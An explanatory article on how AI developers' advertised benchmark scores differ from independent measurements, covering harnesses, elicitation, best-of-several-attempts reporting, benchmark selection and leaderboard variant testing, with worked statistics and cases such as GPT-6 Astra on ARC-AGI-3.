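# Advertised and independently measured AI capabilities, and when staged trials are informative

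## What is a capability claim, and who checks it?

A capability claim is a statement that an AI system can do a certain kind of task, at some success rate, under some conditions. Developers publish such claims when they release language models, software vendors put them in advertisements, and arms manufacturers make them about weapons such as the HX-2, an AI-guided attack drone. Researchers, regulators and armies independently test many of the same systems and often get different figures.

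For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announced the language model of that name in September 2026, reported a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test that uses unfamiliar puzzle environments. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, led with a score of 62.7%, at a cost of $26,000. Neither figure is false. According to the news site EconoTimes (2026), ARC Prize recorded both. It got 62.7% with its own standard test software and 99.9% with a "Provider Adapter", which Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, describes as OpenAI's own set-up. A reader who sees only the 99.9% would not know that the model scored lower with ARC Prize's standard software.

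### The parts of a claim

A complete claim states the task, the success rate, the conditions, the cost and the comparison. In this invented example, an advertisement leaves some of these out. A company sells an assistant that answers customer emails. In an internal test on 200 refund requests from one shop's archive, the assistant reached the right decision on 90%, with a request counted as solved if any of three attempts was right. The assistant was given the shop's refund policy, and each request cost $4. The shop's own staff, with one attempt at each request, got 84% right at $3 a request. The company then advertises that its assistant "resolves 90% of customer emails, beating human staff."

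"Customer emails" includes complaints, delivery questions and threats to sue, none of which the company tested. The advertisement also omits the three attempts allowed per request. If every request were equally hard and each attempt independent, with chance *p* of success, then 1 − (1 − *p*)³ = 0.9, which makes *p* about 0.54. If some requests are easy and others hopeless, the first-try rate could be anywhere from 54% to 90%, and readers can't tell where from the advertisement. The first-try rate is what matters to customers, because they get only one reply. At 54%, the system does much worse than the staff, who are also cheaper. A shop without a written refund policy should expect an even lower rate.

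Workado, an Arizona company, sold a program that guesses whether a person or an AI wrote a text, and advertised it as 98.3% accurate. In a 2025 complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, traced the number to students in Norway who had built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and posted their test results online. Workado advertised their result for academic text and, the FTC alleged, did not test the program on marketing copy, which was most of what its customers submitted. On non-academic text, the students' best accuracy was 74.5%, and their model identified only 53.2% of the AI-written passages.

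The FTC then made a smaller version of the same mistake when its press release gave the accuracy on general-purpose text as "just 53 percent". But 53.2% is the share of machine-written text that the model caught, whereas accuracy is the share of all texts, including human-written ones, that it classifies correctly. On a set with equal numbers of human and machine texts, a detector that catches 53.2% of the machine texts and clears about 96% of the human ones has an accuracy of 74.5%.

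Readers check the comparison in a capability claim least. Chan, in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024), reviewed several launch announcements from that period. OpenAI reported that its model GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 academic subjects. GPT-4o had used chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model work through a problem in steps, but OpenAI compared its score with those of rivals that had not. Under the rivals' method, GPT-4o scored 87.2%, which reduces its lead over Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus (86.8%) from 1.9 points to 0.4. OpenAI's caption disclosed the prompting method for GPT-4o but not that the other models had gone without it. Chan found that, in general, specific statements about benchmark scores are almost always correct, and that the problem is the headline above them.

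### Benchmarks, harnesses and elicitation

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) adds a third element, the "phenomenon" that the tasks and scoring rule are meant to measure. In its example, GSM8K, the tasks are grade-school word problems, the scoring rule is an exact match with the right answer, and the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. People care about the score only as evidence of that reasoning.

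A language model on its own only turns text into more text. To take a test, it needs a harness (also called a "scaffold"), the software around the model that supplies the prompts, tools, memory, retries and limits. ARC Prize's standard harness, for instance, lets a model carry forward notes that it selects. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that a test of an AI agent is a test of the model and the harness together. Changing the harness can move a score by more than the gap between many rival models. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, the research group Epoch AI reports that a change of harness alone moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and that of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15.

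Elicitation is the effort a tester puts into drawing out a system's best performance, such as by rewording the instructions, allowing more reasoning or adding tools. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance for outside testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that too little elicitation misses abilities the model has, while the wrong kind fits the set-up to the particular test questions and raises the score without any gain in ability. To prevent the second error, testers try things out on a handful of questions, tune their prompts and settings on perhaps 70–80% of the items, and take the reported score only from the remaining 20–30%, which they have not looked at before. The guidance ranks failure to separate tuning from final testing among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

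Testing every model with the same harness makes their scores easier to compare, but that harness may suit some models badly. A harness fitted to each model gives a better idea of the best it can do. Epoch AI recommends a standard harness for ranking models, and the leading commercial products for finding out how far the technology can go. On that view, Astra's 62.7% is better for comparing it with other models under ARC Prize's standard conditions, and 99.9% is a better guide to what OpenAI's customers might get out of it, provided that they use a similar set-up and that ARC-AGI-3 resembles their work.

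A self-reported score is one the system's developer measured and published. An independent score comes from a body that neither built nor sells the system. The Astra case does not fit neatly into either category, because OpenAI advertised the 99.9% but ARC Prize recorded it. Who ran the test and who designed the set-up are separate questions, and both are worth asking.

### Three questions about any score

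People who argue over a score are often arguing about different things. One may doubt that a second run would produce the same number. Another may accept the number but doubt that the test measures the ability it is named after. A third may accept both but doubt that the ability will carry over to ordinary use.

Whether a number repeats is in principle the easiest of these questions to settle, but few people can try. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) assembled about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule, the record lacked at least one setting that a second tester would need, such as the limit on answer length. On 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and outsiders had reported, the developers' entries gave none of the basic settings, and the outsiders' entries gave 16.6% of them on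 average. For 98.2% of all pairs, only one party had reported any result.

A score reported without one of its test settings can still be accurate, and sometimes the setting hardly matters. Epoch AI ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss with various prompts and settings on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, and got averages from 74% to 80%. That spread was no more than chance would produce. With 198 questions and a score near 77%, the standard error is about three points, so a second run that differs by four points does not refute the first. Only 16.0% of the 445 benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare their results.

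A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is meant to measure. In the social sciences, a "construct" is a quantity that nobody can measure directly the way they can measure height. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats the capabilities of language models as constructs, so evidence for them has to come from patterns among scores. If MATH and FrontierMath both measure mathematical skill, a model that does well on one should tend to do well on the other (convergent validity). Scores on the two should also correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on a geography quiz (discriminant validity). If every benchmark correlates equally with every other, they may all be measuring a general ability to do well on benchmarks.

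Analysts usually use a latent factor model to specify which abilities a benchmark measures. It treats a model's score on benchmark *j* as a weighted sum of a few hidden abilities plus an error: *x*ⱼ = λⱼ₁*f*₁ + … + λⱼₖ*f*ₖ + *e*ⱼ. The weights λ, which the analyst estimates from many models' scores on many benchmarks, show how heavily each benchmark draws on each ability. A "mathematics" benchmark that draws mainly on the same hidden ability as a geography quiz is misleadingly named.

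Bean and colleagues found that only 53.4% of the benchmark papers they reviewed offered any evidence of construct validity, meaning that the benchmark measures what it is meant to measure. They give the example of AIME, an American mathematics exam that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. Language models struggle with large numbers, so a high score on AIME questions is little evidence that a model can solve problems that involve them.

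Whether the ability carries over to use is a question of external validity. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) phrases it as "To whom and where do findings generalize?" and separates it from the question of what a test measures, because a good answer to one does not answer the other. For example, the 98.3% figure for Workado's detector was a fair measure of how well the model spotted academic abstracts written by ChatGPT. Nobody has shown that the figure would not repeat on such abstracts, but it did not hold for other kinds of text. European regulation has begun to reflect similar distinctions. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as summarised by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, requires model evaluations to show internal validity (that the result is not an artefact of the test),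 external validity and reproducibility.

### Who does the checking

Research groups do much of the public testing. Epoch AI, a nonprofit funded mainly by philanthropic grants, runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond and publishes logs of the individual exchanges for most of its benchmarks. When it tested OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath, the model scored well below the figure OpenAI had announced. METR, another nonprofit, is best known for estimating the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, measured by how long the tasks take humans.

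Benchmark owners such as ARC Prize write a test, keep some of its questions private and certify the scores. Commercial testers such as Artificial Analysis run many models through the same tests and sell or publish comparisons of ability, speed and price.

Government institutes also test advanced models. The best known are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST. They are also trying to set out how such testing should work. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026) says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". NIST has since set up a voluntary programme. Defense One (2026) reported that models in the programme work on blind data that NIST does not intend for training, starting with image analysis.

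Military test offices are much older than any of these. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, for example, oversees trials in which ordinary troops use a weapon under realistic conditions. The kinds of checker differ greatly in their access to the system and in who funds them.

### When the test understates the system

Bugs in a test can easily lower a model's score, so an independent result is not necessarily more accurate than the developer's. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of published research. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader marked "96.12" wrong because it was checking for "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness that made exact reproduction impossible. With the bugs fixed and a less restrictive harness, the score was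 95%. Anthropic made both changes at once, so its account does not show how much each contributed. Developers also have a stronger motive to investigate a disappointing score than a flattering one, so their corrections will tend to raise scores.

Outside testers have found the same sort of fault in their own work. GPQA Diamond offers four options per question, so guessing yields 25%, yet Epoch AI measured 15% for Yi-34B-Chat because the model's answers were not in the required format and received no credit. Companies that host models for paying users can also cause errors. In one experiment, Epoch AI found hosts that cut answers short, returned empty ones, or, in Amazon's case, did not receive the setting for how much the model should reason. The problems were worst for newly released models, which are the ones people most want tested quickly.

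A benchmark's answer key is sometimes wrong. Epoch AI puts the error rate in the first version of FrontierMath at 43% for the three lower tiers and 40% for the hardest, and rescales FrontierMath scores in its combined index to account for these errors. If only 57% of the lower-tier questions can earn a point, a raw score of 50% becomes about 88%.

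## How far apart are developers' scores and independent scores, and why?

Developers' scores and independent scores mostly agree to within a few points on simple question-and-answer tests, but the gaps have been much larger on some harder tests. Where anyone has traced the cause, it has usually been a difference in how the two parties ran the test.

### Eight models on GPQA Diamond

Epoch AI compared developers' scores with its own on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. For each of eight developers, it used the best model it had tested among those released between 2023 and 2025. Seven of the reported scores came from the developers' own papers, posts or documentation. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch AI used a third party's figure that Mistral had endorsed.

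| Model | Reported score | Epoch AI's score | Standard error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 | −2.7 |

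Epoch AI used a z-test to check whether any gap was larger than chance would produce, where *z* = (reported − measured) / standard error. If only chance separates the scores, *z* falls between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time, and statisticians conventionally call values outside that range significant. The values furthest from zero here are 1.0 for Llama 4 Maverick and −1.0 for Mistral Large, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 32% of the time. Epoch AI concluded that most developers' scores are close to its own and that systematic over-estimation is probably rare.

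But the test could not have detected a small overstatement. If a share *p* of *n* questions is answered correctly, the score has a standard error of about √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 198 questions and 85% correct, that is 2.5 points, so a developer would have to overstate its score by about five points before the test flagged it. If every developer overstated by 1.5 points, the test would flag any one of them only about 9% of the time, compared with 5% if all were accurate.

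Six of the eight reported scores are higher than Epoch AI's. This is weak evidence that developers' scores are systematically higher, because six or more would come out that way 14% of the time if each score were equally likely to be higher or lower. The average gap is more informative. It is 0.7 points in the developers' favour, with a margin of error of about 1.9 points either way, based on Epoch AI's standard errors. The data are therefore consistent with no overstatement and with an average overstatement of up to 2.5 points, but are hard to reconcile with a much larger one.

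The standard error includes chance variation in which 198 questions ended up in the benchmark. Epoch AI and the developers used the same questions, so this variation affects both scores alike. Comparing the answers question by question would remove it and reveal smaller gaps, but Epoch AI would need the developers' individual answers.

Epoch AI included only one top model per developer, which also left out at least one clear mismatch. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs, with a standard error of three points, so the gap is more than three standard errors. Epoch AI attributes the gap to different settings but could not say which ones, because testers often do not report their prompt or temperature.

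GPQA Diamond is also among the easiest benchmarks to run consistently. The model answers each four-option question with a letter, without needing tools or any memory of earlier questions. Close agreement between developers' and independent scores on this test is therefore weak evidence that they would agree on tests of agents.

### Where the scores came apart

In December 2024 OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, announced that the company's reasoning model o3 could solve over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, where other models solved about 2%. He said o3 had done so "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning it did a great deal of computation on each problem. Epoch AI, which built FrontierMath with funding from OpenAI, tested the public version of o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%. The news site BusinessGhana pointed out that OpenAI's December results had also included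 a lower-bound score that matched Epoch AI's.

Chance does not explain a gap of 15 points. The two sets had 180 and 290 problems, so the standard error is about three points for the score of 25% on the first and two points for the 10% on the second. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness or more computation, or that the different problems were responsible. The problems cannot be the whole explanation if the later set contained the earlier one. If o3 had solved the same 45 of the original 180 problems and failed all 110 new ones, it would still have scored about 16% on the later set, rather than 10%.

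The model had also changed between December and April. ARC Prize, which had tested the December version, said the released o3 was a different model "tuned for chat/product use" and that every version on sale was smaller than the one it had tested. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimised the public model for speed and cost. OpenAI's December figure was probably accurate for the system it tested, but customers could not buy that system in April.

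On ARC-AGI-3, an interactive puzzle test, the harness accounts for most of the gap. According to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 70.3% on ARC Prize's standard harness and 100% with an adapter that carries the model's reasoning from one move to the next. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with an adapter and 49.8% without one.

Changing the harness also changes which model comes first. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness with 81.2%, about 11 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. In ARC Prize's *Results*, Fable 5.2 has 97.7% and GPT-6.2 has 100%. Both are apparently adapter scores, since the OpenAI and Google models' figures there match those models' adapter scores.

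Comparing scores from different harnesses can also exaggerate progress. In the same list, OpenAI's score rises 92 points, from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 in July 2026 to 99.95% for GPT-6 in September. But only the July score came from the standard harness, on which GPT-6 Astra got 62.7%. The gain on that harness was about 55 points, which is still extraordinary for two months.

### Figures that changed after publication

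A developer's own figures can be unsettled even on the day of a launch. OpenAI first published its GPT-6 Astra announcement shortly after 2 p.m. on 3 September 2026, then withdrew it and republished it later that afternoon with different numbers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies for the magazine *Fortune*. These are some of the changes:

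| Figure | First version | Republished | 4 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, internal version of ExploitBench (cybersecurity) | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |

The mathematics changes briefly widened Astra's lead, since its score stayed at 97.6%. Other changes raised competitors' scores. On HealthBench Professional, a medical test, Fable 5.1's score rose from 56.6% to 58.1%, and the score of Anthropic's Opus 5 rose from 54.5% to 56.4%.

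OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluation scores vary by a few points depending on the exact model version, the harness and the run, and that it had made fixes so that the numbers "represent our best estimate of available model performance". Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, was not surprised, because those details are typically still changing in the last days before a launch. He wants companies to state what changed whenever they revise a score. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford were more suspicious. They said a company can quickly re-run a test under different conditions to maximise its score, and complained that OpenAI's technical documentation did not even give the number of items in the hallucination test.

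The missing number of items matters because chance could easily produce a drop from 4.2% to 2% with 200 items, but very probably not with 1,000. In any case, the two models' rates fell together and then returned to exactly their earlier values, so a change of set-up that was later reversed seems likelier than random variation. OpenAI did identify the cause for the ExploitBench figure. The 11.5% came from a level of reasoning that customers could not buy for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the company was considering going back to 5.5%.

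### What can differ between two runs of the same test

**Prompt and sampling.** A tester has to word the question and choose sampling settings, mainly the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of each word. Epoch AI found that four popular programs for running GPQA Diamond used four different wordings and three different default temperatures (0, 0.5 and 1). Its experiment with gpt-oss suggested that these choices hardly matter for recent reasoning models on a simple test. Older models were much more sensitive. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) reports that Meta's LLaMA-65B scored 63.7% on MMLU, an exam across 57 subjects, with testing code from Berkeley and 48.8% with another widely used program. The two programs used different prompts and extracted the answer differently. Changing only the prompt template moved the MMLU scores of early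 Mistral models by up to 24.6 points.

For agents, the harness usually matters more than any other part of the set-up, as the swings of up to 11 and 15 points on SWE-bench Verified showed. Epoch AI concludes in its review of that benchmark that the harness determines performance as much as the model's raw capabilities do.

Stronger models seem to depend less on the harness. Vals AI, a company that tests models, ran Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on a simple public harness called mini-SWE-agent and got 78.2% and 78.8%. Their headline scores, as collected by the website Live in the Future, were 80.8% and 80.6%. A score near 80% on 500 tasks has a standard error of 1.8 points, so the gaps of 2.6 and 1.8 points could be due to chance, although both headline scores were higher, as expected.

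**Environment.** Some agent tasks will not run on a particular tester's machines, so testers sometimes leave them out. OpenAI reported GPT-5's result on 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though it used all 500 for later releases. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains why it omits 16 tasks and calculates the effect. Omitting them would add 3.2 points to the score of a model that solved every other task but none of the 16. For GPT-5 mini, the actual difference was 0.1 points.

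A badly sealed environment can distort scores more, because an agent may find the answer in it. Epoch AI blocks network access and deletes the part of each project's history that contains the human programmers' fix. In February 2026 it upgraded its harness, environments and limits on the amount of text at the same time, and scores rose significantly. An independent score can therefore change while the model stays the same, and a tester's old scores may not be comparable with its new ones.

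Evaluators can also disagree about how to grade the same answer. Masters and colleagues regraded saved outputs from several benchmarks under different rules. On MLE-Bench, which has agents enter machine-learning competitions, the pass rate was 34.2% under one definition of a pass and 13.3% under another. On τ-bench, which simulates customer service, switching graders reversed the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

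Scores can differ because testers count crashed runs differently. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, solves 60, fails 30 and crashes on ten because a server stopped responding. Its score is 60% if the tester counts the crashes as failures and 67% if the tester excludes them. Either choice is defensible if readers know about it. Masters and colleagues examined 50 popular software repositories for training and testing models and found none that reports failed, errored or skipped runs alongside the headline score. In 31 cases the software dropped failures without showing how many, and in 11 it included them in the score without any indication.

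**Access to the model.** Most outside testers reach a model through an API, an interface for programs. Developers often offer more than one, and the older or more generic kind may lack features. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer API, and the Chinese developer MiniMax reports a difference of 23 points on τ-bench. Both companies have an interest in those figures, but it is plausible that the choice of API affects scores.

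Many companies host open models, and a model's score also depends on which one runs it. The larger version of gpt-oss needs more than 32,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) to answer GPQA Diamond properly, and some hosts don't allow that many. Epoch AI considers the host the biggest source of variation in results for open models.

Scores can also differ because a developer tested a different version of the model from the one it released. OpenAI's o3 is the clearest case, but Meta also admitted in April 2025 to promoting benchmark scores for a version of a model that differed from the one it had made available to developers, BusinessGhana reported. Meta denied artificially boosting Llama 4's scores, but Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" the results, according to Forlini. Llama 4 Maverick nevertheless passed Epoch AI's z-test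 on GPQA Diamond, so a developer's score on that benchmark can hold up even when its other claims do not.

**Compute budget.** Many models have a setting for how much they reason before answering. More reasoning generally helps, but how much depends on the rest of the set-up. On ARC-AGI-3's standard harness, ARC Prize measured 17.5% for GPT-6 Astra at low effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. With OpenAI's adapter, the same two settings gave 98.0% and 98.6%. On the standard harness, Astra also did better with no reasoning (35.2%) than at low effort. So nobody can correct a published score by subtracting a fixed number of points for the harness and another for effort.

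### Counting the best of several attempts

A score also depends on how many attempts count. If a model solves a task 20% of the time and gets ten independent attempts, it fails all ten with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so it succeeds at least once about 89% of the time. A company could truthfully report that 89% even though the model fails 80% of individual attempts. In general, if each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the best-of-*k* score is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

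The 89% score is useful to a customer who can tell which of the ten answers is right. Programmers with thorough automatic tests can more or less do this, as can mathematicians with proof-checking software. Someone who asks for ten legal memos and has to pick one blindly gets only the 20% success rate of a single answer.

Even occasional mistakes by the checker remove much of the benefit. Suppose it accepts every right answer but also one wrong answer in ten. Each attempt then has a 20% chance of producing an accepted right answer and an 8% chance of producing an accepted wrong one. The checker accepts at least one of the ten answers about 96% of the time, and an accepted answer is right 71% of the time (20 out of 28), so the overall success rate falls from 89% with a perfect checker to about 69%.

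As in the refund example, the calculation assumes that all tasks are equally hard. If the model always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest, its score after ten attempts is still 20%. The formula gives the highest best-of-*k* score possible for a given first-try rate.

Readers can work backwards from the formula to find how low the first-try rate might be. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.2% "within four attempts" on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a compiled program does, according to OpenAI's launch figures, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced. Its first-try rate could be anywhere from 70% to 99%. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* reports that OpenAI's smaller model o3-mini, on its high setting, got 20% on FrontierMath given eight tries. Its first-try rate could be as low as 2.8%. With a Python tool, the same model got 32%.

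Snorkel AI (2026) avoids the ambiguity on its Senior SWE-Bench leaderboard by distinguishing three rates: tasks solved on a single trial (pass@1), on at least one of three trials (pass@3) and on all three (pass^3). A model with a 20% chance of solving each task on a given trial would score 20%, 49% and 0.8%. Pass^3 is the most relevant rate for anyone planning to leave an agent unsupervised.

Majority voting is a more modest technique that does not need a checker. The model answers a question many times and submits its most common answer. Epoch AI noted that developers could use it to inflate their GPQA Diamond scores, but found no evidence that they had.

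Reporting the best of several settings is harder to spot. Forlini reported that a disclaimer on the Astra announcement reads "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort". If six effort levels were equally good and each measured score had an independent random error with a standard deviation of two points, the highest of the six would be about 2.5 points too high on average. The pre-publication draft that OpenAI sent to journalists gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, which is what ARC Prize measured at maximum effort. The published announcement used 99.9%, which ARC Prize measured at the "high" setting, two steps down. The change is small and OpenAI's disclaimer covers it, but the new figure is the highest of six scores.

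### Standard or tailored harness?

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues that a standard harness may test a model under conditions that nobody would use it in. The company was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, scored only 7.8% on a set of puzzle games. Its researchers examined the attempts and found that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but had to work out the game again each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also began deleting the oldest moves.

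OpenAI then turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning between moves, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material that the standard harness would delete. On ARC-AGI-3's public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on those games. The standard result therefore made GPT-5.6 Sol look far worse than people at learning a new game, although it was not very far behind them with the two settings on.

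OpenAI's explanation holds up well, even though the company had an obvious motive to find an excuse and went looking after a bad result. The two settings were general features of its products with no special connection to puzzles, and ARC Prize later found an even larger effect in its own runs of GPT-6 Astra on non-public games. The adapter runs also took less than a third of the time and used 49% fewer tokens on the games that Astra solved both ways.

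ARC Prize replied in July that its official scores use a standardised approach without provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize has since added that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, takes a similar view of coding tests. It runs every model on one plain harness with only a command line and avoids the developers' own harnesses for fairness, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

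A developer who is allowed to adjust the harness can keep adjusting it until the score goes up, which Epoch AI describes as a risk of "hill-climbing on the evaluation". Outsiders also cannot inspect everything a tailored harness does. For example, the adapter for Astra preserves a reasoning state that ARC Prize cannot read, whereas the notes the model carries forward on the standard harness are visible.

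Still, a harness that relies on visible notes will favour models that write good notes. The Decoder reported that the July dispute was partly about whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's model through an older type of interface that lacked features of the one used for Anthropic's Claude. Epoch AI has a similar problem because it tests OpenAI's models through the Chat Completions interface, which OpenAI calls "legacy" and advises developers not to use. This should make little difference on GPQA Diamond, where each question is a single exchange, but it could understate a model's ability on tasks with many steps.

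The better choice depends on which error would do more harm. A customer choosing between two models for the same software can reasonably rely on a standard harness, especially one that resembles that software. Someone who needs to know whether a model could help attack a power station should worry more about an underestimate, because an attacker can use whatever harness works best. For that purpose, a low score on a generic harness is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

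ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score and labels each one, which seems the right policy for any tester that can afford it. The twelve Astra runs in its table, at six effort levels on each of two harnesses, cost about $360,000 in total.

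## How can a repeatable score still overstate ability?

A developer and an outsider can run a test the same way, get the same score and both overestimate the model's ability. The developer may have reported only the benchmarks on which its model does well, or tried many variants and published only the luckiest result. The questions may have been in the model's training data. The benchmark may give credit for work that nobody would accept.

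### Choosing which benchmarks to report

A company that releases a model usually announces its results on a selection of benchmarks. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) counted 231 benchmarks in the announcements of 139 models that 11 leading developers released in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% were each used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in the announcement of just one model. The most common, the mathematics exam AIME 2025, appeared in only 46.8% of announcements.

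Someone comparing two models will find few benchmarks that both companies reported. Companies also describe the same benchmark differently. LiveCodeBench's creators call it a coding test, but only 53.7% of the announcements presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have listed it under reasoning, and xAI once listed it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

Choosing which benchmarks to report can create a lead even when every score is exact. Suppose two models are equally good on average over 20 benchmarks, but the gap between their scores varies across benchmarks with a standard deviation of four points. If one company reports only the six benchmarks that favour its model most, it will show an average lead of about 4.4 points. Its rival could show a similar lead by reporting the six that favour its own model most.

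Baack and colleagues did not show that developers hide bad results. They looked at announcements but not technical documents, where a company may report more. Also, 28.1% of the benchmarks first appeared in 2025, so other developers had little time to adopt them.

Developers also have a good reason to drop old benchmarks. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that several leading models score above 90% on MMLU, so the test no longer distinguishes them. The developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no scores on MMLU or the mathematics test MATH-500, which doesn't imply that the models do badly on them. But the paper adds that a developer may also omit a benchmark for strategic reasons or to save money, and outsiders can rarely tell which reason applies.

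A company can also choose which competitors to compare itself with, and test them carelessly. Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026), in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, cite a review of 76 papers that claimed machine learning could solve partial differential equations faster than conventional numerical methods. In 60 of them, the researchers under-reported how well the conventional methods did. These were scientific papers, and companies launching products are presumably more tempted to do the same.

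Developers could remedy this by naming their benchmarks before they see the results, or outsiders could run every model on one fixed set. But someone has to pay for those runs, the set goes out of date as models improve, and developers know exactly what to train for. A widely used benchmark can also be flawed. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research directly contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. More than 60% of the mentions of the benchmark that Baack and colleagues found came after that report, so it did not noticeably deter developers.

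### Choosing the best of many variants

LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena, is a vote-based leaderboard. A visitor types a prompt, reads two answers from unnamed models and picks the better one. The site estimates each model's strength with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that A beats B depends only on A's lead in points, *d*. That chance is 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), so a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time.

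The best-known dispute over this leaderboard concerns Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta promoted with the score of a version it had not released. Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, said the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results" in an interview quoted in *The Benchmark Trap* (2026). If so, each score could be repeatable on the variant that produced it, but no single model had achieved them all. Meta has denied artificially boosting its results.

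Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that LMArena let some developers privately test several unreleased variants and publish only their preferred variant's score. In a sample of votes from January to March 2025, they identified 27 private variants from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, ten from Google, and none from academic laboratories.

The best of 27 scores will be too high even if all 27 variants are equally good. Each measured score is the true score plus a random error, because the number of voters is limited. The chance that one variant's error is below *x* standard errors is Φ(*x*), the cumulative probability of the normal distribution. The chance that all 27 errors are below *x* is Φ(*x*)²⁷, which is about one half when *x* is 1.95. So the highest score has about an even chance of being at least 1.95 standard errors too high, compared with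 about 2.6% for a variant tested on its own. On average, the highest score is 2.0 standard errors too high.

Singh and colleagues entered the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. The margins of error were about 21 points either way. If those are the usual 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical entries would score about 22 points too high. A 22-point lead corresponds to only a 53% chance of winning a vote, but an error of that size could move a model up several places.

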